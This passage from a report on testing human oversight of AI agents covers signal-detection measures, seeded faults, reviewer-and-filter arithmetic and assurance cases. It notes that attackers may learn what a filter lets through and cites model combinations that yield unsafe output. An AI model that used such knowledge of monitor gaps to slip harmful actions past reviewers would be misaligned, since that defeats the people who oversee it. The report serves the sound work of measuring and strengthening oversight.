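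The framework has had little testing. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a form for describing an organisation's oversight and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example showed that two people shared the job of oversight, so each might leave it to the other. This was useful to find, but nobody compared organisations that used the form with organisations that did not. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into criteria that a tester can apply.

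### Why test results for agents expire

Armed forces have long experience of testing whether equipment is fit for use. Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified the assumptions about the system under test that each testing method relies on, and found eight in total.

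| What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents put together new actions as they work |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose their own sources |
| They know which tools and systems it connects to | People add tools and agents after the tests |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Small differences add up along a chain of steps |
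| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without any declared change |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities as circumstances change |
| The behaviour of the parts predicts that of the whole | Agents pass one another free-form messages that nobody specified |
| A human operator can act as a control on the system | Agents work faster and are harder to understand, and there is more to watch |

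To show the trouble with sampling classes of behaviour, Richard and colleagues describe an invented system that reassigns military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another moves the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" and checks only the harmless one will learn nothing about the dangerous one.

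Testing the parts separately can be just as misleading. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two AI models each complied with a malicious user less than 3 per cent of the time. When the user combined the models, 43 per cent of the attempts produced unsafe output. Because the misuse was deliberate, these figures don't predict how often a team of agents would go wrong by accident.

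Testers of ordinary software repeat their tests when a new version arrives, but an agent with memory can change without one, so its test results can become outdated. In another invented example, an agent maintains the picture of nearby ships for a naval task group, and each officer coming on watch inherits it. The picture mixes sensor observations with the agent's inferences from earlier watches, and the officer cannot tell which is which. None of that memory existed during the tests, but nothing prompts anyone to repeat them because the software has not changed. Wiping the memory would restore the system that the testers approved, but the officers would lose the continuity they wanted from the agent.

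Richard and colleagues suggest that testers keep a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly run a sample of real inputs through it. If its answers differ from those of the working system, the behaviour has drifted. They also want each piece of evidence to have expiry conditions and somebody responsible for what remains uncertain. They have not settled how large a change should trigger new tests. Agents vary from run to run even when nothing has changed, and for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than this variation.

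They left the last assumption, supervisability, for later research because testing it requires experiments on people and a reliable measure of the agent's performance. Suppose an operator approves 97 per cent of an agent's proposals. If 98 per cent of them are sound, this amount of trust seems about right. If an update or a change in the agent's memory lowers the share of sound proposals to 90 per cent, an operator who still approves 97 per cent trusts the agent too much, but nobody will know without measuring the agent again.

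Richard and colleagues worked from public documents, so classified programmes may already have answers to some of these problems.

Richard and colleagues treat test results as part of an *assurance case*, which, like OpenAI's safety cases, links evidence to a claim about the system. This helps show where testing is weak. A tester may have a reasonable claim and accurate evidence but no good argument connecting them, because the agent in service is no longer the one that was tested. Richard and colleagues think that the methods documented so far cannot support broad claims about a whole system, but that narrower claims about a particular role under stated conditions may be possible.

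### Hits, false alarms and the time to stop

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must pick out signs of trouble from everything else. The overseer's *hit rate* is the share of harmful actions they recognise, and their *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions they wrongly treat as harmful. Both rates are needed, because an overseer who rejects every action has a perfect hit rate but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

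Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of how well somebody can tell harmful actions from harmless ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. A reviewer with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 scores 1.28 + 0.52, or 1.8. A colleague with rates of 0.60 and 0.05 scores 0.25 + 1.64, or 1.9. The two are almost equally good at telling the actions apart, but the first is much readier to reject.

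The remedy depends on the reviewer's d′, which measures how well they distinguish requests that should be approved from those that should be rejected. A low d′ suggests the reviewer needs better information, more time or more training. A reviewer with a good d′ who rarely rejects anything may be responding to pressure from the organisation, for instance because the last person who refused a request had to defend the decision to an angry manager.

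Logs usually contain only the rejection rate, which does not show how many harmful and how many harmless requests a reviewer rejects. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a careful reviewer might reject 9 of them and 1 harmless request, while a careless reviewer might reject 1 harmful request and 9 harmless ones. Both reject 1 per cent of requests. Richard and colleagues point out that approvals become more common both as a system improves and as approving becomes a habit. They recommend recording every rejection and the reason for it. These reasons would soon distinguish the two reviewers, but only if somebody checked whether they were right.

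Recognising a harmful action also has to happen early enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < intervention window

Testers should measure the three times separately, because different changes shorten them. OpenAI's 35-second halt, for example, shortens only the last. An average can also leave out failures. If a supervisor notices six of ten faults after about two minutes and never notices the other four, the average time to notice is still about two minutes. The share of all faults that the supervisor stops within the window is more informative, because it counts an unnoticed fault as a failure.

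### Planting faults

To calculate a hit rate, testers have to know how many harmful actions occurred, including those everyone missed. In real work nobody knows this, so testers plant faults, known as seeded faults, and count how many the overseers find. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of ordinary bags.

A perfect score on a small number of seeded faults proves less than it seems to. If overseers miss a share p of faults, the chance that they miss none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. That value is close to a simple fraction:

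p ≈ 3 / n

If overseers catch all 60 seeded faults in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. If they miss one of the 60, that upper bound rises to about 8 per cent. Testers would need 300 faults without a miss to lower it to 1 per cent.

The formula assumes independent trials. Sixty faults given to one reviewer in one afternoon are evidence mainly about that reviewer on that afternoon. Testers need to spread the faults over different people, shifts and workloads, including a proportionate number of night shifts.

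What a test measures also depends on where testers plant the faults. If software filters an agent's requests before a person sees them, testers can plant a fault after the filter to test only the person, or before it to test the filter and the person together. Using both shows whether the filter or the person is failing. The faults must also be safe to miss. A test request to delete customer records has to point at dummy records, or a missed fault will delete real ones.

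Some oversight happens before the agent starts, as when the research-group leader writes rules for her mail agent. Baum and colleagues think that such oversight arguably satisfies Article 14. A tester can check it by planting situations instead of faults. The mail agent might receive a message from a journalist using a private address, or a request for unpublished results from someone who claims to be a former student. The tester would count how many of these messages the agent forwards to the leader, as her rules require. Her alertness doesn't affect the result, so a miss means that the rules were incomplete or that the agent did not follow them.

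### A day's work for one reviewer

An invented example shows how the measurements combine. An office's agents send 500 requests a day, 5 of them harmful, and one reviewer has 480 minutes a day to check them. Each request goes ahead after a delay unless the reviewer objects. The reviewer objects in time to nine out of ten of the harmful requests they recognise.

If the reviewer looks at all 500 requests, each gets about 58 seconds. If the reviewer's hit rate on seeded faults is 0.4 at this speed, they will stop 5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.8 harmful requests a day.

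The office then installs a filter that passes 96 requests a day to the reviewer, including 80 per cent of the harmful ones, and lets the rest go ahead. The reviewer spends five minutes on each and has a hit rate of 0.9 at this speed. Working the same hours, the reviewer now stops about 3.2 harmful requests a day (5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The filter is technology, the decision to let the other 404 requests go ahead unseen is procedure, and the five minutes per request is organisation, because it concerns how much time a task gets. The reviewer is the same person, with the same skill and training, but a manager who saw only the hit rate rise from 0.4 to 0.9 might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had improved.

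The office could also make other changes:

| Arrangement | Factor that changes | Harmful requests stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried review of all 500 | – | 1.80 |
| Hurried review, with training that raises the hit rate to 0.6 | People | 2.70 |
| Filter and five minutes each | Technology, procedure and organisation | 3.24 |
| The same, but every filtered request waits for a yes | Procedure | 3.60 |
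| Filter and five minutes each, but the filter passes 95 per cent of harmful requests | Technology | 3.85 |
| No filter, and enough reviewers to give all 500 five minutes | Organisation | 4.05 |

The last arrangement stops the most harmful requests but needs more than five reviewers. The order of the others depends on the invented rates, so it isn't a general ranking. If the filter passed only 40 per cent of harmful requests to reviewers, even careful checking would stop only 1.6, fewer than hurried review of everything. The break-even point is about 44 per cent. The office can't assume that its filter is above this, so it has to test the filter by planting harmful requests ahead of it.

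If the reviewer also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of harmless requests, the filtered arrangement produces nearly 5 wrong rejections a day and fewer than 4 correct ones. Staff who send requests will notice that more than half of the refusals are mistaken and may start to press for quicker approval. At the same false-alarm rate, hurried review would produce about 25 wrong rejections a day.

### Changing one factor at a time

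Testers can check whether a factor helps by changing only that factor and planting the same kinds of faults before and after. This can go wrong, as the office's example shows.

| Harmful requests stopped per day | 58 seconds per request | Five minutes per request |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.80 | 0.78 |
| Filter | 1.44 | 3.24 |

If the office installs the filter but the reviewer still spends 58 seconds on each request, perhaps because a manager has assigned other work for the time saved, the number of harmful requests stopped falls from 1.80 to 1.44. If the office allows five minutes per request without a filter, the reviewer can check only 96 requests, picked at random, and the number falls to 0.78. An office that tested either change alone would therefore reject it, although the two together almost double the number stopped.

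SPAR-H's multipliers could not represent such a reversal. Testers have to try the two changes in combination, which takes more trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling 3.24 from 1.80 by the usual statistical standards, the office would need about 45 harmful requests under each arrangement, which it could collect in nine working days per arrangement. An office with one harmful request a month would need almost four years per arrangement, so in practice it would have to rely on seeded faults.

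People who know they are being tested may take more care than usual, which might explain part of the improvement in the first trial of the surgical checklist. Secret tests avoid this, but reviewers who discover them may resent them, as subordinates resent a badly used directed telescope. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that planted faults will appear, but not when, and to keep planting them indefinitely. The extra care then becomes part of the normal working conditions that the test measures.

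Oversight is harder to test when the harms are rare. A reviewer who meets a planted fault every day has a reason to stay alert. The hit rate from such a test will probably be too high for a reviewer who has seen nothing wrong for eleven months and, like Bainbridge's operator, is watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Testers could plant faults at closer to the real frequency, but they would then need years to collect 60.

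Seeded faults also cover only the harms that testers have thought of. The people who wrote the rules for Claude's practice tasks did not foresee a form for tips about murders, so they are unlikely to have planted one in a test of their reviewers. Asking outsiders to invent the faults would help a little. Gaube and colleagues note that somebody may attack the oversight, for instance by learning what a filter lets through. A fair test would therefore include people who try to get harmful requests past the filter and the reviewer.

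When the agents change, testers have to start again, since a new model's mistakes may be harder to spot. A filter that software engineers adjusted for the old model's mistakes may also pass fewer of the new ones to the reviewer. The office should repeat the seeded-fault test with each new model before giving it full access, and keep some of the old faults to check whether the reviewer has changed too.

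### An assurance case for the reviewer

Suppose that the office plants 60 harmful requests ahead of the filter over several weeks, and that the filter and the reviewer together stop 39 of them in time. That is 65 per cent, close to what the example's rates predict. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably at least 54 per cent. An assurance case based on this result would contain the three parts that Richard and colleagues describe, together with their conditions for expiry and an owner:

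- *Claim.* With this agent, this filter and up to 500 requests a day, the office stops more than half of the harmful requests before they take effect.
- *Evidence.* The results of the 60 planted requests, with the times, the reviewers' reasons and the 21 failures.
- *Argument.* Why the planted requests resemble real ones, and why the weeks of the test resembled ordinary weeks.
- *Expiry.* A new model, a different filter setting, a busier day than the claim covers, a different reviewer, or six months.
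- *Owner.* A named manager who has the authority to suspend the agents when the case expires.

An outsider should question the argument more closely than any other part. If somebody in the office wrote all 60 requests in one afternoon, the requests may resemble one another more than they resemble anything an agent would send. The argument would be stronger if the office had copied the requests from real incidents, including the ones the reviewer had missed.

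Since up to 46 per cent of harmful requests may get past the reviewer, a manager could use permissions to block deletions and payments until somebody approves them, and leave the reviewer to check the actions that staff can reverse. The office would then need to repeat the test, because the reviewer would be seeing different requests.
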